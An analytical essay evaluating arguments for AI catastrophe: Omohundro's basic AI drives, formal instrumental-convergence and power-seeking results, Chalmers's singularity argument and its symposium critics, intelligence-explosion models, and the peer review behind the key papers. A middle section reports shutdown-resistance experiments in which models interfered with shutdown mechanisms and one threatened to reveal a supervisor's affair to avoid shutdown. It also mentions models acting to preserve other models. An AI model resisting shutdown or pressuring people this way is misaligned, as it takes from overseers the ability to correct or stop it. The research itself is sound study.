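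*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, made a related criticism of the chess example. It argued that a chess program searches only through chess positions and that its goal has no meaning outside the game, so extra computing power would never lead it to consider stopping its operator. This is true of ordinary chess programs and explains why none has resisted shutdown. But Omohundro was describing a robot that can reason about the effects of its actions in the world. The post grants that a program with that much scope might well find the tactics he feared, and says that this should not surprise us.

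### Trade or force

In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, Waser (2008) proposed that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a state that intelligent systems approach from many different starting points. Cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, just as energy and matter do. So if Omohundro's reasoning is right, a machine should have a drive to get along with others.

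Whether a machine would do better by fighting people than by trading with them depends on how strong it is. Suppose that trading is worth 40 units of resources to it, and that seizing everything is worth 100 if it wins the fight and nothing if it loses. It does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 40%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the general point that an AI has less reason to start a conflict if it could threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, later gave Waser much the same answer. They thought his intuition was reasonable as long as the machine was not much more powerful than the whole human race.

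So Waser's argument succeeds against Omohundro's for machines of modest power, but not for the superintelligence that worried Bostrom. How reassuring it is depends on claim 2.

### How far the paper supported claim 4

The paper strengthened the case for claim 4 by making the danger depend less on a bizarre mistake. Omohundro would say that the particular goal hardly matters, because a machine that plays chess or proves theorems has the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser to stay on and acquire resources. A sceptic could therefore no longer dismiss the danger just by saying, as they could after reading Bostrom, that no competent team would build a paperclip maximiser.

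But that support depends on three conditions. The machine has to pursue goals by acting in the world, its goals have to give little weight to people or their instructions, and it has to be strong enough to do better by force than by cooperating. Omohundro included the first in his definition of artificial intelligence, mainly used examples with simple goals, and limited the argument to "sufficiently powerful" systems. Outsiders had to judge how likely each condition was with little help from him.

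The paper offers little support for the other claims. Omohundro does not forecast when human-level AI might arrive (claim 1). The self-improvement drive gives a machine a reason to become superintelligent, but is not evidence that it could do so quickly (claim 2). He assumes that a machine could have inhumane goals (claim 3). He does not estimate the probability of catastrophe (claim 5), and his advice to build human values into AI is not an endorsement of the Singularity Institute's programme (claim 6).

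### Later attempts to prove it

In 2012, Bostrom argued that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. This thesis, now usually called instrumental convergence, prompted several attempts at a mathematical version.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in every region, and what it can do depends on its resources. Let *u* be the best result it can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from the region where people live, and *v* the result it can achieve with that region's resources. Let *d* be the most that the state of the people's region could matter to the agent. If taking the resources yields more resources than it uses, and *v* is greater than *u* + *d*, then every optimal plan involves taking them.

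They illustrated this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit to turn another bit from 0 to 1. It scores points only for 1s in the regions it cares about. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about.

The two authors acknowledged that their theorems are not difficult, that the agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model represents self-preservation only crudely. The model also has no way for extra resources to hurt the agent. The proofs confirm that Omohundro's conclusion about resources follows from premises like his, but critics mostly doubt the premises.

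In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more ambitious result, which drops the assumption of any particular goal and counts goals instead. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, *V*\*(*s*) is the best total reward the agent can collect starting there, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. They proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal.

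For example, suppose an agent has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. One is being off, and the other two require staying on. Being off is the best outcome in two of the six ways to assign the rewards, and staying on is better in the other four. If *n* outcomes require staying on, being off is best in one of every *n* + 1 assignments.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that counting goals does not tell us which goals a trained machine will have. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but this hardly makes a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same counting, most agents should now prefer to go there. He argues that if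 this conclusion seems silly, the one about shutdown should too.

Thorstad also separates three claims that writers often treat as one. Power might be useful for most goals, agents might pursue it, and they might pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. Only the third and strongest claim leads to catastrophe, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish it. His case against the informal arguments relies partly on language models showing good moral understanding in conversation. That is weaker evidence, since a model can answer a moral question correctly and still act badly when it has a task to finish.

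Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the idea by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He found only three biases in what it would choose: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards having more choices later. He found none towards survival or resources as such. For example, a machine whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources. However, his method treats the value of each possible world as independent of the value of every other, which isn't true of real goals. Someone who wants paperclips will value two worlds similarly if they contain similar numbers of paperclips. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

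Of these philosophers, Tarsney reaches the conclusion most favourable to Omohundro. He finds some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, but he also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. If one option gives an agent a laboratory and another gives it a ship, which brings more power may depend on what the agent wants to do. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives, so the argument is again strongest for very powerful machines.

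### Shutdown experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test real systems. Thorstad recounts a test, set in a fictional scenario, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled a planned shutdown.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran a larger study of thirteen models, with more than 100,000 trials. They gave each model a simple task and told it partway through that it was about to be shut down. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of trials when not instructed to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72%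 for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which put shutdown above everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Models obeyed instructions to allow shutdown less often when these were in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions, and in some conditions the rate of interference reached 97%.

A Google DeepMind team investigated the cause in a similar setting and reported in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000 trials, and in another 1,000 where the instructions added that a newer model would replace it. The models also complied whenever they were told to shut down after finishing the task. The team saw little evidence of a survival drive and thought ambiguous instructions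 were a simpler explanation.

Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One argued that a model that resists being switched off because it could not then finish its work is reasoning in exactly the way that had always worried people, and that for now it gives clear instructions more weight. Another replied that reasoning about the task at hand is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and saw no additional evidence of such a tendency.

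Both have a point, but the result is closer to Omohundro's argument than the phrase "survival drive" suggests. His chess robot does not value survival for its own sake either. It resists being turned off because it has games left to play, and if its goal were to finish one game, it would have no reason to resist afterwards. The experiments also fit the words "unless explicitly counteracted", although a few clear sentences were enough to counteract the tendency in most of these models. The experiments are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. As Thorstad notes, nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a stubborn problem. The models were also far weaker than the systems Omohundro had in mind.

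Other findings suggest that models may learn self-protective behaviour from human writing, a source Omohundro did not discuss. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reported that longer, more open-ended prompts increased talk of self-preservation in ten of twelve models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them. It attributed this talk to the large amount of human writing about survival in the models' training data. Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to save another robot only if that helped it win more games.

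## What Chalmers's 2010 paper supported and how its critics answered

Omohundro's argument is strongest for machines far more capable than people, but neither he nor Bostrom gave much reason to expect such machines. In *The Singularity*, which developed from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Chalmers concentrated on whether to expect them. He said that others had often discussed the main themes, and he aimed to state Good's reasoning more rigorously.

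### Three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" was his label for superintelligence, which he described as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
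2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence. In his argument, "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. He thought "within years" might be reasonable for the later steps, but preferred a cautious claim that would still be interesting if true.

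Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. The extension premise could still be true if engineers were able to build AI+ but a nuclear war or a worldwide ban stopped them. It would be false if they had AI and were free to improve it but never worked out how. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves might not want to continue, or might stop others from continuing.

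Chalmers gave no probability for the conclusion, so an outsider who wanted one had to guess the chance of defeaters. Someone who gave each premise 90%, assuming the earlier ones were true, and put the chance of no defeater at 60% would get about 44%. With 70% for each premise, the result would be about 21%.

### Emulating a brain

In his main argument for the equivalence premise, Chalmers claimed that the brain is a machine, because it consists of parts that interact according to laws. He then claimed that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce a brain's patterns of behaviour. The result would be AI, since for this argument he measured intelligence only by behaviour.

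That choice let him avoid some old disputes. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a simulated brain might not have a mind. Chalmers disagreed, but pointed out that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had one. Roger Penrose had argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers might then build a device using the same processes. He allowed that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, might affect the brain, though he saw little evidence for this.

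This is a good argument that human-level AI is possible, but it gives little indication of when it might arrive. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. To be conservative, he allowed a second century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings. That would mean human-level AI by about 2300, whereas claim 1 concerns the next century or so.

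His opinion that AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100 therefore needed other support, and he gave little. But he did explain that he would be surprised to see it within three decades because he thought the biggest obstacle was software rather than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Emulation is also a poor basis for the extension premise, which requires a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers noted that getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Likewise, copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He expected AI+ to come from a method such as machine learning or artificial evolution, perhaps with fast emulated brains helping to develop it. This seems plausible, since it would be a strange coincidence if every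 such method stopped working at exactly the human level.

### When each gain leads to another

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent machines grows in proportion. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose the first AI+ scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 10% more. The table shows what happens if every later generation also gains 10%, if the gain halves each time (Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns), and if the gain is 10% divided by the generation number.

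| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% ÷ generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 | 116 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 | 119 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 | 156 |

With a steady 10% gain, the 49th generation scores more than 100 times as much as the first AI+. If the gain halves each time, no machine ever reaches 122. In the last column, the score keeps growing but takes about 620 generations to double.

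The time each generation takes also matters. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion of this kind in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general rule for models like these: growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite growth, but his argument needs only enough generations to reach superintelligence.

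Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thought a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. His one example was Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, but that it allowed him to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance.

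Chalmers also argued that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. In 2012 he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its individual thoughts were no deeper than theirs.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers restated the argument in terms of a narrower skill, such as programming. If we can build better programmers than ourselves, and they can build better ones still, programming ability will explode. Whether other abilities explode too depends on how closely they are linked to programming, which he called a substantive open question. A machine that is brilliant at programming but no better than us at strategy or persuasion is less of a threat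 than the superintelligence Bostrom described.

### Values and virtual worlds

About a fifth of the paper discusses how to get a good outcome, and about two-fifths discusses life after a singularity, mostly whether people could survive having their minds uploaded to computers.

Chalmers wrote that if a powerful AI+ ever had the wrong values, we could expect disaster by our own standards, though he did not try to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thought that even if a machine was not hostile, but valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run. He stated this in a few sentences and cited Omohundro, so he endorsed claim 4 but added hardly any new argument for it.

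Chalmers was less certain than Bostrom about claim 3, that a superintelligence's goals need not be humane. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, but Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, a superintelligence might be supremely moral. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume's view, but said he could not be certain.

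Most of Chalmers's advice concerned how to give machines good values. He preferred AI based on emulated or enhanced humans, because it would probably keep roughly human values. Otherwise, builders should try to make machines value human survival and well-being, among other things. If a machine learns or evolves, they can influence its values only indirectly, through what they reward or select. A machine that aims to fulfill our values might also change them to make that easier. Builders could give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people have time to study each generation before allowing the next.

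Chalmers also recommended developing early systems inside simulated worlds with no direct access to ours. He did not expect this to contain a superintelligence, because people have to observe the machine to get any use out of it and, as Bostrom had also warned, it could persuade them to let it out. Chalmers still thought confinement could give people some time to examine weaker systems.

### The symposium

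In 2012 the journal that had published the paper devoted two special issues to it. The guest editor, Awret (2012), writes in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the plan at a party during a 2010 conference on consciousness. The issues contained 26 commentaries, some invited and some submitted, by 28 authors, including nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. The commentaries came too late to help an outsider in 2010, but they show how well the argument held up when academics examined it.

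By Chalmers's count, four commentaries endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, about eleven were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. These figures are a poor guide to academic opinion, because people who think a subject is silly seldom write articles about it. At least six contributors had already worked on self-improving machines or the future of AI: Bostrom, Shulman, Hanson, Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They wrote four of the roughly fifteen favourable commentaries and none of the wholeheartedly sceptical ones.

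Fewer than half of the commentaries were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen. The ten sceptical ones attacked different parts of the argument:

| What they questioned | Commentators |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI (equivalence) | Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, Chris Nunn, Arkady Plotnitsky, Selmer Bringsjord, Igor Aleksander |
| Improving on it (extension) | Drew McDermott |
| Reaching superintelligence (amplification) | McDermott, Bringsjord, Aleksander |
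| Whether we will avoid catastrophe first | Jesse Prinz |
| Whether people can measure intelligence fairly | Daniel Dennett |
| Whether the conclusion is strong enough to matter | Hanson |

The other sixteen mostly developed the idea or discussed something else. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) assumed for the sake of argument that human-level AI and its successors were possible, then asked whether such a machine might escape the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object. His paper gives an outsider very little evidence about whether the machine will exist.

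### Objections and replies

McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the table's halving column. Chalmers replied that he had defined his series so that each machine is more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the objection logically, but a definition cannot ensure that anyone can build the next machine, so McDermott's worry remains as a doubt about the proportionality thesis. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers agreed that one method was unlikely to be enough, but he expected cleverer machines to keep finding new ones.

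Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful class, and so can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers's answer seems sufficient. He replied that such classes have little to do with intelligence as we normally understand it. A mouse, an ordinary person and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it.

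Chalmers made his clearest concession to Shulman and Bostrom, who both took superintelligence seriously. He had argued in 2010 that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom replied that our own existence may tell us little about how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone who asks the question must live on one of those planets. They thought that separate lines of evolution, such as the one that led to the octopus, provide better evidence that intelligence is not so hard to produce. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to this defence of the evolutionary argument, but he accepted that the argument should play only a secondary role.

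A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised the most revealing challenge. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers. They could train better ones still, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would believe this. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Designing AI may well be different, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so to be convincing Good's argument also needs evidence that proportionality holds for designing AI.

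The symposium provided hardly any scrutiny of the proportionality thesis. According to Awret's introduction, Aleksander warned of diminishing returns in design, but Chalmers answered him only on other points. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the thesis, since the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities.

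### How the six claims fared

The weak form of Claim 1, that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, held up well in the symposium. Several critics thought that AI would lack something people have, such as understanding, a body or a culture, but Chalmers pointed out that engineers could try to build those in too. The stronger form, that AI would arrive within about a century, was little more than his opinion. Claim 2 remained a serious possibility, though nobody had examined its main assumption closely.

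Claims 3 and 4 received much less scrutiny. Three commentaries were mainly about how to manage a singularity, and at least four others touched on machines' values or on existential risk. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would stop anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers doubted this would work, because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, and a rival project could get ahead of it. Roman Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI and thought people should never release it. Goertzel and Yampolskiy were both looking for protection against the danger rather than asking how likely it was.

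Hanson came closest to disputing claim 4. He compared conflict between people and machines to ordinary conflict between generations, and thought contracts and other familiar institutions could handle it. Chalmers replied that people might have too little to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. As with the choice between trade and force, much depends on how far the machines outmatch people, and therefore on claim 2.

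On claim 5, McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention, and Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered with a modest request that is hard to refuse. He said that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, while millions went on thinking about the environment.

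The symposium did not test claim 6, about the Singularity Institute's programme. Yudkowsky advocated building machines with provably friendly values. In 2010 Chalmers called this "a sort of ideal that we might aim for", but he thought it would be optimistic to expect people to reach AI that way.

### The amplification premise since 2012

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gave the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. He granted that AI might reach roughly human level and questioned only the later growth that the hypothesis requires.

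He made two criticisms of the Turing example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains will continue through many generations. The example also relies on equating intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and a careful reader could have made them in 2010.

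Thorstad also gave reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas usually become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on that research. Bottlenecks can limit growth too. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program's work, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up that part. Extrapolating rapid growth is also risky, and a 1960 model that did so projected an infinite human population by 2026.

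His argument from measured performance is less convincing. He noted that exponential increases in computing power have led to only linear gains in, for example, the ratings of chess programs. But on the standard chess scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, so it is safer to judge a machine by what it can do than by the shape of its performance curve.

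Thorstad also attacked a faster explosion than the one Chalmers had defended. He noted that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considered this too slow for most versions of the hypothesis, but it is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed. Slower growth does weaken the case for catastrophe, as Thorstad argued, because rivals would have more time to catch up and people more time to react.

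Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in *rebooting the singularity*. They argued that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. Their evidence for rapid growth involves what economists call the returns to research, *r*. In a simple model, doubling the total research done on a piece of software multiplies its efficiency by 2 to the power *r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of total research then takes about 13% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without limit. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer, and progress slows.

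Researchers can thus try to measure whether the proportionality thesis holds, but they have not yet settled it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive. For software that solves linear programming problems, a common kind of optimisation, the 90% interval for *r* in *rebooting the singularity* is 0.82 to 2.42, once corrected for a misprint that a reader spotted. This range includes both slowing and explosive growth.

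The same reader questioned whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher would do a thousand times the work, since they would all share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of one excellent researcher could learn different things, and that a laboratory hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates as it grows. Both have a point, and the disagreement matters because the model assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of copies.

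Computing power could be a bottleneck too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that extra thinking is of little use without more computers to run experiments on. If so, an explosion in software alone would stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also considers research tasks that still need people. In its model, progress is limited by how fast software makes better use of existing chips or how fast AI takes over those human tasks, whichever is slower.

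AI systems have meanwhile begun to do some of this research themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as having moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority, with AI agents automating more of the work. This is evidence for the start of the process that Good described, but not yet for proportionality. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that the gains may not keep compounding even if systems get better at making improvements over a few generations, and that a large gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner. It proposes tracking the size of each gain together with the time and resources it took, and checking whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields.

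## What publication in each venue certified

Few outsiders in 2010 would have worked through the expected utility theorem or the proportionality thesis for themselves. They could more easily notice that all four papers had appeared in journals or conference volumes, and that some counted as peer reviewed.

The label "peer-reviewed" covers very different practices. One journal may have several specialists read a manuscript for weeks and send it back for changes, while a conference may have someone read a summary. A reader with no knowledge of AI can find out which kind of review a paper had by looking up who ran the venue, who did the reviewing, what share of submissions got in and how long papers could be. Much of this is public, because journals post their back issues, conferences leave their calls for papers online and authors thank their referees.

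### The journal Bostrom had helped to found

*Existential Risks* appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, and Bostrom thanked "several anonymous referees" at the end. Oxford University's repository also lists it as peer reviewed, but that is weaker evidence because the entry dates from 2008 and lists as publisher an institute that took over the journal only in 2004.

Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the *Journal History* page on its website. The World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004. It is now called the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, its third name.

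Bostrom was the first editor, but Hanson had taken over by October 1998. By July 2001 the editor was Mark Walker, a research associate at the University of Toronto. Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, announced the new name that month, although the journal's own history dates the change to 2004. So Bostrom probably did not accept his own paper, but he did send it to a journal that he had created and that his successors were running.

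In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians mailing list that he hoped the journal would gain a reputation for academic quality, and asked volunteer reviewers to describe their degrees, publications or projects. He may well have found capable people this way, and Walker may have used others in 2002. But someone who volunteers on a transhumanist mailing list probably already thinks that nanotechnology and superintelligence deserve serious discussion. Such a referee could catch a mistake in Bostrom's reasoning about invisible aliens, but was less likely to question whether a badly programmed superintelligence belonged on his list of risks.

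The journal was also tiny. Its contents list gives a single article for each of the first twelve volumes, from March 1998 to September 2002 (Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2003). People who edited the journal at some point wrote five of the twelve. Hanson wrote two, and Bostrom, Walker and James Hughes wrote one each. Walker's article came out in the same month as Bostrom's, apparently while Walker was still editor. None of this is improper, and new journals often depend on their founders for material, but it means that the journal was partly a group of colleagues publishing one another's work.

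The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports a historical acceptance rate of roughly 20%. If that rate held in the early years, the twelve articles came from about sixty submissions. But a low rate is impressive only if some of the rejected papers were good, and a young journal without a reputation may not attract many good papers. The editors also say they welcome subjects that many mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". In 2002, a sound paper on human extinction might have had few other outlets, because the subject didn't belong to any one discipline. But a journal with this policy will also receive papers that others rejected for good reasons.

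The paper has more than a hundred references, and Bostrom thanked well-known philosophers such as Peter Singer for discussions. A reader could reasonably conclude that it was serious scholarship and that several people had read it critically, but not that anyone had endorsed the 25% figure. Bostrom had presented that figure as his subjective opinion, so a referee could think it far too high and still recommend the paper.

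### Six pages in a conference volume

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is on pages 12 to 17 of a 2003 volume on decision making in humans and machines. Bostrom's website lists the publisher as the International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics, which also sponsored conferences.

The best available guide to how the International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics chose papers is its call for the 2005 meeting, two years later. The institute promised to have all submitted abstracts peer reviewed, with abstracts due on 30 March and answers to authors by 9 April. Authors then had another month to finish a paper of at most five single-spaced pages, and every selected paper would go into the proceedings.

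The rules in 2003 may have been different, but if they were similar, the reviewers decided before they saw the paper. The abstract printed with a later version of Bostrom's paper describes a survey of ethical issues, a discussion of what motivations to give a superintelligence, and some thoughts on whether to speed up its development. It doesn't mention the paperclip maximiser or the argument that a rational agent would keep its top goal. Reviewers who read only that abstract could judge whether the topic suited the conference, but not whether the reasoning was sound.

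The paper was reprinted in the journal *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* in 2006, according to Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, and in Susan Schneider's collection *Science Fiction and Philosophy* in 2009, where it fills eight pages. Schneider's choice shows that a philosopher found the paper worth teaching. But the reprints are not extra tests of the argument, because an editor who reprints a paper usually wants something short and lively that students or other readers will enjoy, and doesn't send it out to be checked again. Any mistake in the 2003 version could easily have survived into 2009.

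### A workshop in Memphis

Omohundro's paper has the most misleading label of the four. IOS Press, an established academic publisher, published the ten-page paper in the proceedings of the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held at the University of Memphis in March 2008. "Artificial general intelligence" meant machines with broad, humanlike abilities, as opposed to programs for a single task.

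The conference had respectable backing. Williams (2007) circulated a call for papers that listed a programme committee of forty people, some from Brown University, Carnegie Mellon, IBM Research and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The organisers promised that anonymous reviewers would assess the papers. Just over four months later, Klein (2007) posted a call to the SL4 list, which said the university was hosting the conference "in cooperation with AAAI", the main American scholarly society for AI. So the organisers were looking for authors both in universities and in the forums. Klein and the committee's co-chair, Ben Goertzel, worked at Novamente, a company that was trying to build such a machine and helped sponsor the conference.

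By its own figures, the AGI-08 conference (2008) accepted 49 of its 66 submissions, or 74%. Even if the reviewers had ranked every submission perfectly, acceptance would have shown only that a paper was not in the bottom quarter.

It is also doubtful that the promise of anonymous review covered Omohundro's paper. The April call described two kinds of submission, full papers of 12 pages and position statements of five. AGI-08's list of accepted papers puts *The Basic AI Drives* in a third group, workshop papers, along with "The Artilect War" and "Engineering Utopia". These came from a post-conference meeting with its own programme committee. AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* describes the meeting as a chance to discuss such implications with proper attention to the technical work. Somebody selected the papers,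 but the organisers may not have sent them to referees.

Many people also read a different text from the one the organisers had accepted. Omohundro's website offers a version revised on 25 January 2008, about eight weeks after authors were due to hear whether their papers had been accepted. In his ten-minute talk, Omohundro said he had made a number of additions online after comments from people in the room, particularly Carl Shulman. Any review of the original submission could not have covered these additions, though they may well have improved the paper.

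More than sixty people attended the workshop, and many of the speakers were trying to build general AI. Omohundro told them that his argument applied to nearly every sufficiently powerful system, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference". People trying to build such systems had some reason to resist that message, so the fact that they printed it counts in the paper's favour. But they had come to Memphis because they thought human-level AI was feasible, so they were not a tough audience for claim 1.

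### Fifty-nine pages in a consciousness journal

*The Singularity* appeared in the strongest venue, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, in 2010. It runs 59 pages, nearly ten times the length of Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, so Chalmers had room to state his premises exactly and answer objections to each.

The Australian National University, where Chalmers worked, lists his article in its research database as peer reviewed. Like Oxford's entry for Bostrom, this one needs some care, because its abstract describes "this chapter" and praises it as widely discussed, so somebody must have copied it from a later book. The peer-reviewed label is probably right, but it doesn't show how many referees there were, what they asked Chalmers to change, or whether the editors had invited the article. Invitation matters because editors are unlikely to turn down an article they have asked a famous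 philosopher to write.

Editors of a journal about consciousness can easily find referees who know the literature on whether an uploaded mind would be conscious or would be the same person, which Chalmers discusses in the last two-fifths of the paper. They have less reason to know anyone who can say whether a 10% gain in intelligence would produce another 10% gain in the next machine. So the referees were probably least equipped to check the part of the paper that matters most for AI risk.

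### How often referees agree

Even a thorough review depends heavily on who does it. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how much reviewers of the same manuscript agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each recommend half of the papers they read, they would agree on 50% of papers by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

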